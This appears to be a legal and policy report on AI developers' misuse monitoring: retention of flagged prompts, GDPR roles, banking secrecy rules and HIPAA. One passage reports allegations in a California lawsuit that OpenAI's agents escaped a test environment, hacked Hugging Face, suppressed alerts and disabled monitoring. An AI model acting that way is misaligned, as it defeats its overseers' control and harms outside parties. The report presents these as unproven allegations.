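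Flagged content can be kept far longer than 30 days. If Anthropic's classifiers flag prompts and outputs as violating its usage policy, it keeps them for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven, even if no reviewer has confirmed the violation. In the earlier example, only about one flag in a thousand was correct. If those flags were not overturned, nearly everything Anthropic kept for two years would be innocent, and the terms do not provide for earlier deletion when a flag proves wrong. This is a more serious problem for a bank than the 30-day retention, because its own security team's work is among the conversations most likely to trigger a false alarm.

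Microsoft says its reviewers are authorised employees who look up individual requests from secured computers after a manager approves temporary access. For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. According to a forum answer on Microsoft Learn, these rules do not cover Claude on Microsoft's platform, where Anthropic handles the prompts and outputs.

A customer with Microsoft's exemption avoids storage and human review, but software still checks its traffic. If the software finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may restrict the account and may ask the customer to accept human review to reduce the risk of further restrictions. In an earlier version of its guidance, Microsoft acknowledged that detection may be less accurate without human review. The exemption therefore reduces safety, though Microsoft does not say by how much.

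### Leaving for models that no developer monitors

Some companies, including Nvidia and the data-analysis company Palantir, responded by restricting employees' use of the most capable models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. Part of their worry was metadata, which AI developers collect even when they do not train on the content, and which zero data retention (ZDR) for prompts does not address.

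Other companies are considering open-weight models, which they can download and run on their own machines or in their own cloud accounts. Forlini reports growing interest in what sellers call sovereign AI, meaning that a company controls the chips, the cloud systems or the models it depends on. If a bank runs an open-weight model itself, its client files never reach the developer, so the developer has no log of them. But the bank must then maintain and secure the system, needs more technical staff, and may have to accept a weaker model for work such as coding or financial analysis. Rob Gregory, the security chief at the consultancy Optiv, described this as trading control for responsibility.

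The bank can still monitor its own employees, and its reviewers are already cleared to see the material. But it loses the AI developer's ability to notice when the same attacker is active at many other companies. Nobody outside the bank can cut off a misused model, and an insider with enough access could remove its safeguards.

Running an open model is also the most drastic way to avoid the 30-day rule. A customer can instead stay on an older Claude model under ZDR or move to OpenAI, and in both cases the developer's real-time checks continue. No one has published a count of how many customers chose each option. The evidence for a large move to self-run models is mostly interviews with executives and consultants, some of whom sell advice on the subject.

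### Does strict retention lower the total risk?

The answer depends on how much misuse moves to places where nobody checks for it. No developer has published real figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose customers' accounts would produce 100 serious misuse attempts a year, including attempts by thieves with stolen keys and by agents that go wrong. Suppose also that 70 would succeed with real-time checks alone, and 40 if records were also stored for 30 days.

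If every customer stays, strict retention cuts the number of successful attempts from 70 in 100 to 40. If some customers leave for self-run models and every attempt there succeeds, each attempt that moves adds 0.6 of a success on average, because its chance of success rises from 40% to 100%. The benefit of retention disappears once 50 of the 100 attempts have moved. If stored records cut successes only from 70 to 60, the benefit disappears once 25 have moved.

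The result depends on how capable self-run models are. If a successful attempt with one does only 70% as much damage, all 100 attempts in the first case would have to move to self-run models before strict retention stopped helping. The argument for strict retention therefore weakens as open-weight models catch up.

The effect of strict retention on total misuse depends on the share of misuse that moves elsewhere, rather than the share of customers who leave. A criminal who wants to avoid monitoring can already download an open model, whatever rule Anthropic sets for banks. The customers who leave because of the rule are mostly legitimate, and a bank that runs its own model no longer has an Anthropic key for a thief to steal. Their departure seems unlikely to move anything close to half of all misuse. Strict retention therefore probably lowers the total risk from misuse, though this calculation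 leaves out the harm if someone breaks into the stored records.

That still doesn't make strict retention the best policy, because developers can now also monitor records that customers hold, rather than storing everything themselves or storing nothing. Suppose that option let 45 of 100 attempts succeed, compared with 40 under strict retention, but everyone stayed. Fewer attempts would then succeed overall than under strict retention if the strict rule drove more than about eight of the 100 to equally capable models that nobody checked.

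## Does the developer monitor for the customer, for itself or because the law requires it?

Under the GDPR, a scan of a patient's note can be lawful or unlawful depending on whose purpose it serves. If the developer monitors on the hospital's behalf, it is the hospital's processor. It can rely on the hospital's legal grounds for handling the note, but it must follow the hospital's instructions and normally delete the data when the contract ends. If it monitors for its own reasons, it is a controller and needs its own legal grounds, and the hospital has to justify disclosing the note to it. If EU law requires it to monitor, that requirement can provide the grounds. The developer's purpose also matters under HIPAA, though the exceptions differ.

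The GDPR protects only information about identifiable people, so it covers the client company's accounts in the lending officer's credit memo only where they concern individuals such as directors or guarantors.

### Who decides why the monitoring happens?

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's national data protection authorities. Under its *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021), a company's role depends on what it does. A company that decides why and how to process personal data is a controller "even if a contract says that it is a processor". Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a supplier acting as a processor becomes a controller for any processing whose purpose it sets itself. One company can hold both roles, so Anthropic could be the bank's processor when Claude drafts the credit memo and a controller when its software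 searches the memo for signs of fraud.

The customer must also decide what the EDPB calls the essential means: which data the supplier processes, whose data they are, how long it keeps them and who has access. The supplier may choose practical details such as software and specific security measures. Under the 30-day rule, the customer decided only whether to use the model, while Anthropic decided to keep every prompt and output, how long to keep them and which of its staff could read them.

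Fixed terms do not by themselves make a supplier a controller. In one of the EDPB's examples, a cloud company offers storage on a "take it or leave it" basis but remains a processor because it stores the data solely for its customers. In another, a marketing firm becomes a controller, and breaks the law, because it uses a client's customer list for its own purpose of developing its business.

The argument against developers therefore runs as follows:

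1. The developer chooses the purpose of misuse monitoring, so it is a controller for that monitoring.
2. A controller needs a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR. Its legitimate interests may provide one.
3. Health data and other "special categories", such as religion and trade union membership, also need an exception under Article 9(2). Legitimate interests is not one of the exceptions.
4. Unless some other exception applies, the developer cannot lawfully monitor prompts that contain patients' data.

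Anthropic's wording supports the claim that it chooses the purpose of the monitoring. In its usage policy, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, Anthropic tells customers that one of its teams will monitor "to enforce our Usage Policy". A hospital may well want Anthropic to stop weapons work and attacks on strangers, but the hospital did not set those aims.

To use legitimate interests as its legal basis, a developer must have a genuine interest, need the processing to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. The GDPR's preamble recognises fraud prevention and network security as legitimate interests. The need for the processing is harder to show. If a developer could catch the same misuse by counting blocked requests, or by analysing records that the customer holds, it will struggle to justify storing everyone's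 full text. Anthropic offers customer-held monitoring, which makes its own 30-day storage harder to defend for customers that could use that instead.

The *Privacy Policy* of the French developer Mistral AI lists the performance of a contract among its grounds for moderation and abuse monitoring. That ground can apply to a person who signed up to use Mistral's models, but a patient whose name appears in a doctor's prompt has no contract with Mistral.

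### Why health data are the hard case

None of the exceptions in Article 9(2) fits misuse monitoring well. A hospital could ask patients for explicit consent, but it would have to let them refuse and keep their notes away from the model if they did. The exception for medical care covers a doctor who uses a model to summarise a patient's history, but not a developer's search for hackers. The exception for legal claims might cover the records of a particular attack, but hardly the millions of innocent requests that a developer stores in case one of them matters later.

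Of the GDPR's conditions, "substantial public interest" comes closest to covering the developer's monitoring. It requires a basis in EU or national law, with specific safeguards for the people concerned, so whether a developer can rely on it varies by country. UK law has a condition for preventing or detecting unlawful acts, which gives a developer there a better argument than the GDPR's text alone would. The developer would still have to show that the monitoring was necessary and served a substantial public interest.

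In a 2023 case involving Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together in bulk, the ban on processing sensitive data applies to the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item, whether or not the company wanted that item. Developers would therefore struggle to argue that the ban doesn't apply because their classifiers look for malware and toxins and any diagnosis in the text is there by accident.

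An earlier ruling, from 2019, is more helpful to developers. The court did not expect a search engine to check every page in advance for sensitive data, and applied the ban only once someone asked for a link to be removed. A developer could ask for similar treatment because it cannot know what customers will type, though this argument is weaker for hospitals, since the developer knows which of its customers are hospitals.

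Banks have a smaller problem, because most account data are not special category data under Article 9. Individual payments can be, since a transfer to a cancer clinic, a church or a trade union may reveal the payer's health, religion or union membership.

### Monitoring as a security service for the customer

Developers can argue that they monitor as processors, which would avoid the Article 9 problem because the hospital's own Article 9 exception would cover the monitoring too. Article 32 of the GDPR requires processors as well as controllers to keep data secure, and the EDPB lets processors choose the detailed security measures. A developer can therefore describe monitoring as one of those measures, which the customer ordered when it signed the contract. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* allow customers to use the service only in compliance with the usage policy, so the customer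 has at least agreed to the rules that Anthropic enforces.

A developer can say it monitors for the customer when the monitoring catches a thief using a bank's key, because that protects the bank's own data. Anthropic also benefits, since fewer break-ins improve its reputation, but the European Data Protection Board does not treat a commercial benefit alone as the supplier's own purpose.

Article 32 concerns the security of the personal data that the supplier is processing, so it doesn't justify monitoring that protects other people. Checking whether a doctor is asking how to culture a virus protects the public, which may be a better reason for the check than data security, but it doesn't make a patient's record any safer.

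Comparing traffic across customers raises a further difficulty, because a bank can instruct Anthropic to analyse the bank's own traffic but has no authority over a hospital's. Cross-session detection is most useful against coordinated accounts when it covers many customers. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) bars the company from combining one customer's personal data with data from others unless data protection law permits it. Matching traffic patterns or numerical fingerprints might comply with that term, depending on whether they still identify anyone. Pooling full prompts from many customers would be much harder to reconcile with it.

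Deletion is the clearest test of whom the developer monitors for, because a processor's purpose ends with the contract. The EDPB says that a processor must then delete every copy unless EU or member state law requires it to keep one. Anthropic promises to delete customers' data within 30 days of the contract's end, except where keeping it "is necessary to combat harmful use of the Services". If a hospital leaves and asks for everything back, Anthropic can still keep flagged conversations, and it would be doing so for its own purpose, whatever role the contract gives it.

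Anthropic can reasonably defend how it introduced the 30-day rule. The EDPB forbids processors to change essential terms without the customer's approval, but Anthropic attached its rule to new models, which customers could decline, and many did. OpenAI's right to withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) from a particular customer during a contract is harder to reconcile with the role of processor, because advance notice doesn't count as approval unless the customer validly agreed to such a change when it signed.

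A developer is probably a processor when it looks for threats to the customer's own account, and a controller when it enforces its own policy to protect others. One classifier can do both in a single pass over the same text, so the developer can separate the two roles only by what it then keeps, who reads it and how it uses the result.

### What developers call themselves

Mistral was the most direct about its role. In the March 2026 version of Mistral AI's *Data Processing Addendum* (2026), since replaced, customers authorised the company to act "as Controller" for automated moderation, including abuse monitoring on its API. The authorisation did not cover API abuse monitoring for customers with zero data retention (ZDR). A hospital could see from the clause that it would be disclosing data to another controller, but the clause also exposed Mistral to the Article 9 argument.

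Anthropic calls itself the customer's processor and makes no exception for monitoring. One of the purposes it lists for processing customers' data is maintaining the "quality, security, and integrity" of its services, and monitoring would probably have to fall under that purpose.

OpenAI also calls itself a processor. Its *Data processing addendum* (2024) expressly counted "platform abuse, trust and safety monitoring" as processing on the customer's behalf. In the version that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2025) no longer mentions abuse monitoring and treats the whole service agreement as the customer's instructions. A bank's lawyers must therefore read the other contract documents to find out what the bank has "instructed" OpenAI to monitor.

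Microsoft takes a position between these. It says that it processes data on customers' documented instructions "and for business operations", but this wording does not make clear which of the two covers misuse monitoring. It also issued a new data protection addendum in November 2026, so a hospital that assessed the previous one should compare them.

The same contracts pose a more basic problem for hospitals, even if nobody monitors the traffic. Anthropic's contract lists "None" under special categories of data, and Mistral's did too. OpenAI's states that the customer does not intend to send sensitive data, though a user may include some "unexpectedly". But a hospital that buys a model to summarise patient notes intends to send health data every day. The GDPR requires the contract to state the types of personal data involved, so the hospital needs a different contract schedule before it sends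 anything.

### Does any law require developers to look?

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. Their developers must test them, assess and reduce serious risks that may arise from their use, keep them secure, and track and report serious incidents. These duties continue after release. But Article 55 does not require developers to read prompts, store them or compare one customer's requests with another's.

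The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way of showing compliance, lists monitoring and filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a safety measure. Its examples of monitoring after release include privacy-preserving logging, user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws, and searches of public forums. A developer that signs the Code must do some monitoring but can choose the methods.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties. Neither law requires developers to inspect customers' content. SB 53 can still make monitoring compulsory indirectly, because California can penalise a developer that promises in its framework to monitor for misuse and then stops. But the developer writes the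 framework and could make that promise narrower.

Duties to report incidents generally apply only to incidents the developer knows about, so a company that monitors less may have less to report. US law, for example, requires providers to report child sexual abuse material they know about but does not require them to search for it.

The American laws would not help a European hospital even if they did require inspection, because the GDPR accepts a legal obligation as a basis for processing only if it comes from EU or member state law. Article 55 of the EU AI Act meets that condition, but its general duty to reduce risks is weak support for storing patients' notes, because it doesn't specify which data to store or for how long.

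A developer that relies on the AI Act to justify keeping records also weakens its other defence, that it keeps them only as the hospital's processor. According to the EDPB, a company legally required to retain data is normally a controller for that retention.

### California's suit against OpenAI

The strongest recent legal pressure to monitor more comes from a lawsuit under older, more general laws. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the complaint, he accuses OpenAI of testing its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

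*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta argues OpenAI misled people about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. He also cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

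California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that OpenAI obstructed the investigation (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). No court has ruled on these allegations.

The reported claims concern OpenAI's own agents, so a win for California would not establish that OpenAI must read a bank's prompts. It could still change how developers weigh the risks. They now have a concrete example of what a state may demand after an attack if they monitor too little, but monitoring too much is also a legal risk in Europe, where fines for breaching Article 9 can reach 4% of worldwide turnover. A developer's lawyers could reasonably recommend more monitoring of internal tests, where there are no patients' records to protect, without recommending more storage of hospital traffic.

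### Would changes to the GDPR settle it?

The European Commission proposed amendments in November 2025 that could weaken the Article 9 argument. According to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, one would allow "incidental or residual" processing of sensitive data when a company develops or operates an AI system, but the scope of this exception needs clarification.

That scope would matter a great deal for misuse monitoring. The developer could call a diagnosis in its abuse log incidental, because it was looking for something else. But the hospital sent the diagnosis deliberately, and almost every request from its wards would contain one. It is also unclear whether "operating" an AI system includes keeping records to investigate its users.

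The 2026 changes to the AI Act allow companies to process special category data to detect bias, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. EU lawmakers could write a similarly narrow exception for detecting misuse, with limits on storage and access. This would answer the Article 9 objection far more directly than a catch-all exception.

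The GDPR amendments are moving more slowly than the AI Act changes and were still going through the EU's legislative procedure in mid-2026, according to ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026). *The Digital Omnibus*, by the campaign group EDRi, reports that the Council's compromise text dropped several of the Commission's proposals, including one to weaken the rules on automated decisions.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has already amended the UK GDPR to make crime prevention a "recognised" legitimate interest, so a controller relying on it does not have to weigh its interests against those of the people concerned. This makes it easier for a developer with British customers to satisfy Article 6. But the developer must still show that the processing is necessary, and it needs a separate condition for health data.

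## What do banking rules require when an AI supplier inspects a bank's traffic?

Banking rules cover a bank's information whether or not it concerns an individual, so they protect the corporate accounts in the lending officer's credit memo even where the GDPR does not. They generally let an AI developer scan, store and even read that information, as long as the bank assessed the arrangement beforehand, put it in a contract and can check that the developer complies. But the law allows only certain recipients to see a few kinds of information, and an ordinary supplier contract doesn't make an AI developer one of them.

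### The United States

The 2023 guidance that keeps US banks responsible for their suppliers also covers supplier contracts. The OCC, which supervises national banks, and two other agencies wrote that effective contracts typically bar a supplier from using or disclosing bank and customer information "except as necessary to provide the contracted activities or comply with legal requirements". No US law requires developers to inspect customers' prompts, so under such a contract misuse monitoring has to qualify as necessary to the service.

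Anthropic can argue that it does, because it will not supply Claude Fable without some monitoring. The argument is convincing for real-time scanning, which applies to every customer, but less convincing for the 30-day log, because Anthropic has supplied Fable to eligible customers without it since September.

The agencies also suggest that the contract specify whether the supplier may give others access to the bank's data or metadata, when it must tell the bank about new subcontractors, and how it will return or destroy data when the contract ends. A bank that lacks the bargaining power to get the terms it wants should assess the remaining risk, then decide whether to accept it, find another supplier or do the work itself. The agencies add that banks may get better terms by negotiating as a group, as the largest ones did with Anthropic in 2026.

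This guidance is not binding, and it may soon change. According to Morrison Foerster, the replacement proposed in September omits the lists of contract terms to consider and gives weight to a bank's "reasonable judgment" about risk. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies will take comments until 16 December, so the 2023 text still applies. If the proposal becomes final, a bank will find it easier to justify accepting a 30-day log, but its lawyers will no longer have a federal list of terms to cite when they ask the supplier to drop the log.

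In April 2026, the agencies revised their separate guidance on testing the models that banks rely on. It now excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, so it will not fill the gap.

The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 limits how financial institutions share non-public information about consumers. Consumers are people who use a financial product for personal or household purposes, so the Act covers a mortgage applicant but not a corporate client. Under the regulation that implements the Act, a bank may give a supplier this information without offering customers a chance to object, but the supplier may use it only for the purpose the bank shared it for. For example, a company that processes accounts could show the records to its auditors or produce them under a valid subpoena,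 but could not use them for marketing.

The regulation also allows disclosures that protect the security of the bank's records or prevent fraud, unauthorised transactions or other liability. Monitoring that catches someone using a key stolen from the bank fits these exceptions well. The fraud exception does not expressly require the bank to be the victim, so a developer might also rely on it when looking for fraud against others, but only in the course of the work the bank hired it to do. A search for people planning to culture a virus does not fit either exception well. No public ruling appears to apply these rules to AI misuse monitoring.

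### The European Union

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires much of what the US agencies only suggest. It governs how banks and other financial firms buy digital services, including access to an AI model. Under Article 28, the bank stays fully responsible and must keep a register of its contracts for these services and assess the risks before signing. Article 29 also requires the bank to assess how dependent it would become on one supplier and, for important functions, the risks of any subcontracting.

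Article 30 requires every contract to protect the confidentiality of data and to name the regions or countries where the supplier will process and store it. The supplier must give notice before changing those locations. A monitoring log is stored data, so the contract must name its location. A bank that lets Amazon Bedrock process requests in several regions has to list them all, since any of them may hold the 30-day copy. A European bank could not complete this clause for Google's GPT logs, because Google has made conflicting statements about where it keeps them.

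Stricter terms apply when the service supports a "critical or important function", one whose failure would seriously harm the bank's finances, services or legal compliance. Drafting one credit memo may not meet that test, but running the bank's loan approval process probably does. For such functions, the bank and its supervisor must have unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. If an inspection would affect other customers, the parties may agree on another form of assurance. A developer's monitoring system holds many customers' records together, so the bank would probably get an outside auditor's report instead of inspecting the system directly.

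Rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025 require a supplier to notify the bank of material changes in its subcontracting for the same functions. The supplier must then wait until the bank approves the changes or the notice period ends without an objection. A bank already using Bedrock for loan approvals could have argued that sending data to Anthropic in June was such a change. AWS could have replied that sending the data was required only with a new model, and Anthropic can make the same argument under the GDPR.

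DORA does not distinguish between software that scans a client file and a person who reads it, and it has no general ban on a supplier using the bank's data for its own purposes. A bank could therefore comply with DORA while agreeing to human review by the developer. The GDPR is stricter about personal data.

### The United Kingdom

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, set out its expectations in a 2021 supervisory statement, SS2/21. Its expectations on audit, subcontractors and data location resemble those in DORA. The PRA expects each bank to choose data locations according to the risk, and does not insist that data stay in the UK.

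The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects controls for data in transit, in memory and at rest. The 30-day log is data at rest, but a safety classifier scans text in memory, so a bank that describes only how the log is encrypted has not addressed the controls for that scan.

A bank must also notify the PRA before it enters or significantly changes a material outsourcing arrangement. Moving such a service from zero data retention (ZDR) to 30-day storage with possible human review could well count as a significant change, though the bank must judge that itself. UK and EU authorities can supervise the most important suppliers directly, but the bank still has all of these duties.

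English banks also owe their clients, both companies and individuals, a duty of confidentiality, which the Court of Appeal recognised in *Tournier* in 1924. A bank may disclose a client's information if the law compels it, if it has a duty to the public to do so, if its own interests require it, or if the client consents. Banks commonly rely on consent through terms that let them use suppliers. The wording of those terms determines whether they cover an AI developer that searches the bank's traffic for attacks on people unconnected to the bank, and probably few banks wrote them with this in mind.

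### Four kinds of information with their own rules

A US bank that suspects a crime files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects these reports. The bank, its staff and its agents may not disclose a SAR or any information that would reveal that one exists. They may share it with FinCEN, law enforcement, the bank's supervisors and some affiliates, but the regulation has no exception for technology suppliers. Many banks nevertheless keep SARs in software hosted by outside companies, and treat the supplier as an agent bound by the same ban. That reasoning is plausible for a supplier that handles the report only on the bank's behalf, but much weaker for an AI developer whose employee opens it to enforce the developer's own usage policy.

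FinCEN's *Cross-Border Information Sharing by Financial Institutions and SAR Confidentiality* (2025) confirms that a bank may generally share the transactions and documents underlying a SAR if this does not reveal whether the SAR exists. US agencies took the same position in a September 2026 statement on what banks may tell customers about suspected fraud. Sidley's *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)* interprets that statement as also covering disclosures to third parties, including other banks. Bank staff still may not confirm or deny that the bank has filed, is preparing or is considering a SAR (Forvis Mazars, 2026).

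The rules differ in the UK and the EU. UK law makes it a crime to reveal that someone has made such a report if doing so is likely to prejudice an investigation. A locked vendor log might not meet that condition. EU law forbids banks to tell the customer or other third parties about the report, with narrow exceptions.

Confidential supervisory information, such as an examiner's findings about a bank, legally belongs to the supervisor. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, is the strictest US agency. Its current rule requires banks to get its approval before giving such information to almost anyone outside. Pasting an FDIC examination report into an outside company's model is therefore probably a breach, whether or not the developer monitors anything. The Federal Reserve already lets banks share its supervisory information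 with technology suppliers under a written contract, if the supplier needs it for the service and agrees to use it only for that purpose.

FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (2026) proposes to drop the approval requirement for suppliers that have a contract with the bank and provide, among other things, "technological infrastructure". The supplier would have to sign a confidentiality agreement under US law that the FDIC itself could enforce in court. It could use the information only for the purpose for which the bank provided it, and only its directors, officers and employees with a business need could see it. These terms would create several difficulties for misuse monitoring:

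- A developer that the bank reaches only through a cloud platform may have no contract with the bank, and so might not qualify.
- Enforcing the developer's usage policy is not the purpose for which the bank sent an examiner's findings.
- A reviewer who works for the developer through a contracting firm is not one of its employees.
- The FDIC counts anything "derived from or related to" its records as confidential, so a classifier's written summary of the prompt could need the same protection as the prompt.

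The FDIC took comments until 5 October and asked whether the agreement should also require the supplier to destroy or return the information. The OCC has proposed a similar rule, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC pushes back comment deadline for disclosure rule* (2026).

Inside information is unpublished news that would move a share price, such as a planned takeover. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation, which the UK has largely kept, forbids anyone who has it from disclosing it except in the normal exercise of their job or duties. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a similar exception in an earlier law covers only disclosures that are strictly necessary for the job. A banker who uses a model to check a draft merger agreement can argue that processing the text is part of the work, and nobody learns anything from a scan that leaves no record. The banker would find it much harder to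 show that the work requires an employee of the model's developer to read the draft.

Companies and those acting for them must also list everyone who works for them and has access to inside information. A bank advising on the merger cannot name a reviewer chosen by the developer. Anthropic's access records might identify that person afterwards, but the list should already have included anyone with access. US law does not require such a list, although brokers must have policies to prevent the misuse of inside information.

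Under Article 47 of Switzerland's Banking Act, a bank's officers, employees and agents face up to three years in prison for deliberately disclosing a client's secret, and a fine of up to 250,000 francs for doing so through negligence. The law protects corporate clients too. A supplier that processes client data under contract can count as the bank's agent and so receive the data lawfully, but lawyers disagree about whether this applies to suppliers abroad, where Swiss prosecutors have less power.

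Views also differ on when disclosure happens. On the stricter view, a bank discloses a secret once an unauthorised outsider could read it, so keeping a log that the developer can decrypt may count as disclosure. On the other view, an outsider has to actually read it. Many banks avoid the question by removing clients' names or asking clients to waive secrecy. A waiver that mentions only cloud storage might not cover a foreign developer's staff reading the files.

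### A suspicious activity report that triggers a classifier

Suppose a hacking group takes over customers' accounts at a US bank and moves the money abroad. The bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which quotes the group's phishing messages and describes its malware. An analyst then pastes the SAR into Claude Fable and asks for a half-page summary. The bank buys Claude Fable directly from Anthropic, with the standard 30-day log.

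1. **The analyst sends the prompt.** The SAR rule applies first, because the document is leaving the bank. The bank needs to be able to say that Anthropic is acting as its agent. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act also applies, since the SAR names customers whose accounts the hackers used, but it allows disclosures to prevent fraud. Under the 2023 guidance, the bank should already have assessed Anthropic and agreed limits on its use of the data.

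2. **A classifier scans it.** The text contains malware details and phishing messages, so the classifier labels it as a possible cyberattack. No person has seen the SAR yet. Nobody has settled whether software can receive a disclosure, but if the bank may use the model at all, a scan that keeps nothing adds little to what the model itself does.

3. **Anthropic stores the prompt and the summary.** There is now a copy of the SAR outside the bank. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR must refuse to produce it and must notify FinCEN. If a court orders Anthropic to preserve or hand over its logs, Anthropic may not know that they contain a SAR, and the bank may not hear of the order in time to object.

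4. **Anthropic stores the classifier's result.** A bare score for cyber risk does not reveal that a SAR exists. A written note that the user "is summarising a suspicious activity report" does, so the ban covers the note as well as the SAR.

5. **An Anthropic reviewer reads the conversation.** This is the step most likely to break the law. The reviewer wants to know whether the user is violating Anthropic's policy, which is not something the bank hired Anthropic to find out. The reviewer may also recognise the hacking group from another investigation. If Anthropic then closes the group's accounts because of what the SAR contained, the hackers could learn that someone has reported them.

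6. **Anthropic decides what to keep.** If it treats the flag as a policy violation, the conversation can stay in its records for up to two years. Suppose the bank's analysts summarise 1,000 SARs a month and Anthropic treats 2% of them this way. After two years it would hold 480 of them, in addition to the roughly 1,000 in the ordinary 30-day log.

The analyst could have sent only the transactions and the malware details. The classifier would probably still have flagged them, but the reviewer would have read facts that the bank is generally free to share. This works only if nothing else in the request reveals the SAR. A file named "SAR draft 3" would reveal it, as would hidden instructions in the bank's application telling the model that it helps to write SARs.

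### What the banks asked for in 2026

The large US banks that negotiated with Anthropic did not ask it to stop monitoring. Anthropic reports that its business customers wanted help extending their monitoring of staff to AI agents. They were concerned about who would hold the records and who would read them.

Much of the negotiation took place through the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk (ARC), whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley, Citi, Bank of America and Wells Fargo. Eight members spent months working with Anthropic, according to Help Net Security. Scott DePasquale, ARC's chief executive, said they had defined "who holds the data, who holds the keys", what automated review may see, and when, if ever, a person may look. The limits on human review matter most for SARs and inside information, because whether the bank has broken the law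 can depend on who reads them.

Munish Kumar Sharma, security chief at Wells Fargo, said of the arrangement, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." The bank also manages the encryption keys. In the SAR example, Anthropic's log would no longer hold a copy of the text and no Anthropic reviewer would read it, though Anthropic's software would still process it. The bank would need its own staff to review the alerts.

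Custody also affects how much administrative work a company faces. A company that lets Anthropic store its data adds what Anthropic calls another "trusted data vendor". It then has to tell its customers, amend their contracts and satisfy its own rules on storing and auditing sensitive data. If a bank has 5,000 corporate clients whose contracts name the suppliers that may hold their files, it would have to amend all 5,000 before the lending officer could use Fable for every client. If the logs go into a cloud account that the bank already uses, no new company holds them.

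These accounts come from Anthropic's September announcement of the product, made before most customers could use it, and from banks that helped design it. They are good evidence of what large banks wanted, but not of whether the system works or satisfies bank examiners. Help Net Security notes that the customers consulted were a self-selected group of large buyers.

Smaller banks have less influence over an AI developer. In May 2026, after a roundtable that included AI and cloud companies, the Consumer Bankers Association (2026), the Independent Community Bankers of America and two other groups jointly recommended changes to the supplier rules. The agencies' September proposal would recognise consortiums through which banks manage supplier risk together. That could give a small bank some of the bargaining power that ARC's members had.

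### What the rules forbid, allow and leave unclear

No US, EU or UK banking rule discussed here bans misuse monitoring outright. What the rules require depends on what information the prompt contains and what the developer does with it. The table assumes that the bank has done its ordinary supplier checks. Entries marked "probably" are interpretations of rules that no authority has yet applied to AI monitoring.

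| Information | Real-time scan, nothing kept | Copy in the developer's log | Developer's staff read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary client files | Allowed if the contract covers it | Allowed if the contract covers it | Allowed if the contract covers it, but unclear in the US when it serves only the developer |
| US suspicious activity reports | Probably allowed | Unclear | Probably forbidden |
| FDIC supervisory information | Needs FDIC approval | Needs FDIC approval | Needs FDIC approval |
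| Inside information, EU and UK | Probably allowed | Unclear | Probably forbidden |
| Swiss client secrets | Unclear for suppliers abroad | Unclear without a waiver | Probably a crime without a waiver |

Removing human review by the developer would resolve most of the entries in the last column, and moving the log to the bank would resolve most of those in the middle column. Neither change would help with FDIC information, because the bank needs approval even to send it to an outside model.

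Until then, a bank can keep the restricted material away from models whose vendor keeps a log. This is fairly easy in an application built for one task, such as the credit memo. In a general assistant, any of several thousand employees might paste in an examiner's letter, so the bank needs its own software to recognise such documents before the prompt leaves its systems.

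## Does health privacy law let a developer monitor patient data?

HIPAA does not stop an AI developer from storing patient information for 30 days, and it may allow the developer's staff to read some of it. HIPAA has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 9 ban on processing health data, so what a developer may do depends mostly on its contract with the hospital. But a contract cannot authorise every use, and stricter laws protect some patients' records.

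### What a hospital's contract can allow

*Security and Privacy* (HHS, 2021), the US health department's regulation, covers information about an identifiable patient's health, care or payments. A hospital's supplier may use this information only as the law requires or as permitted by its written contract with the hospital, called a business associate agreement.

The agreement generally cannot let the supplier do anything with the information that the hospital could not lawfully do itself, but it can include two exceptions. One lets the supplier use patient information "if necessary" for its own "proper management and administration" or to meet its legal responsibilities. The other, called data aggregation, lets it combine information from several health organisations to analyse their operations. The law firm Holland & Hart also counts two exceptions that let a supplier use patient information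 for its own purposes.

Neither exception applies unless the hospital agrees to it. HHS marks both as optional in its sample agreement. A developer that uses patient notes in ways the agreement doesn't permit is directly liable, sometimes criminally.

The supplier must also make reasonable efforts to use only the minimum information necessary for its purpose. The exemption for treatment covers information going to a health provider, and an AI developer isn't one. The rule probably does not prevent a classifier from scanning every prompt, because the classifier cannot find the dangerous ones otherwise. It would be much harder to justify a reviewer opening a patient's whole chart to understand one flagged sentence.

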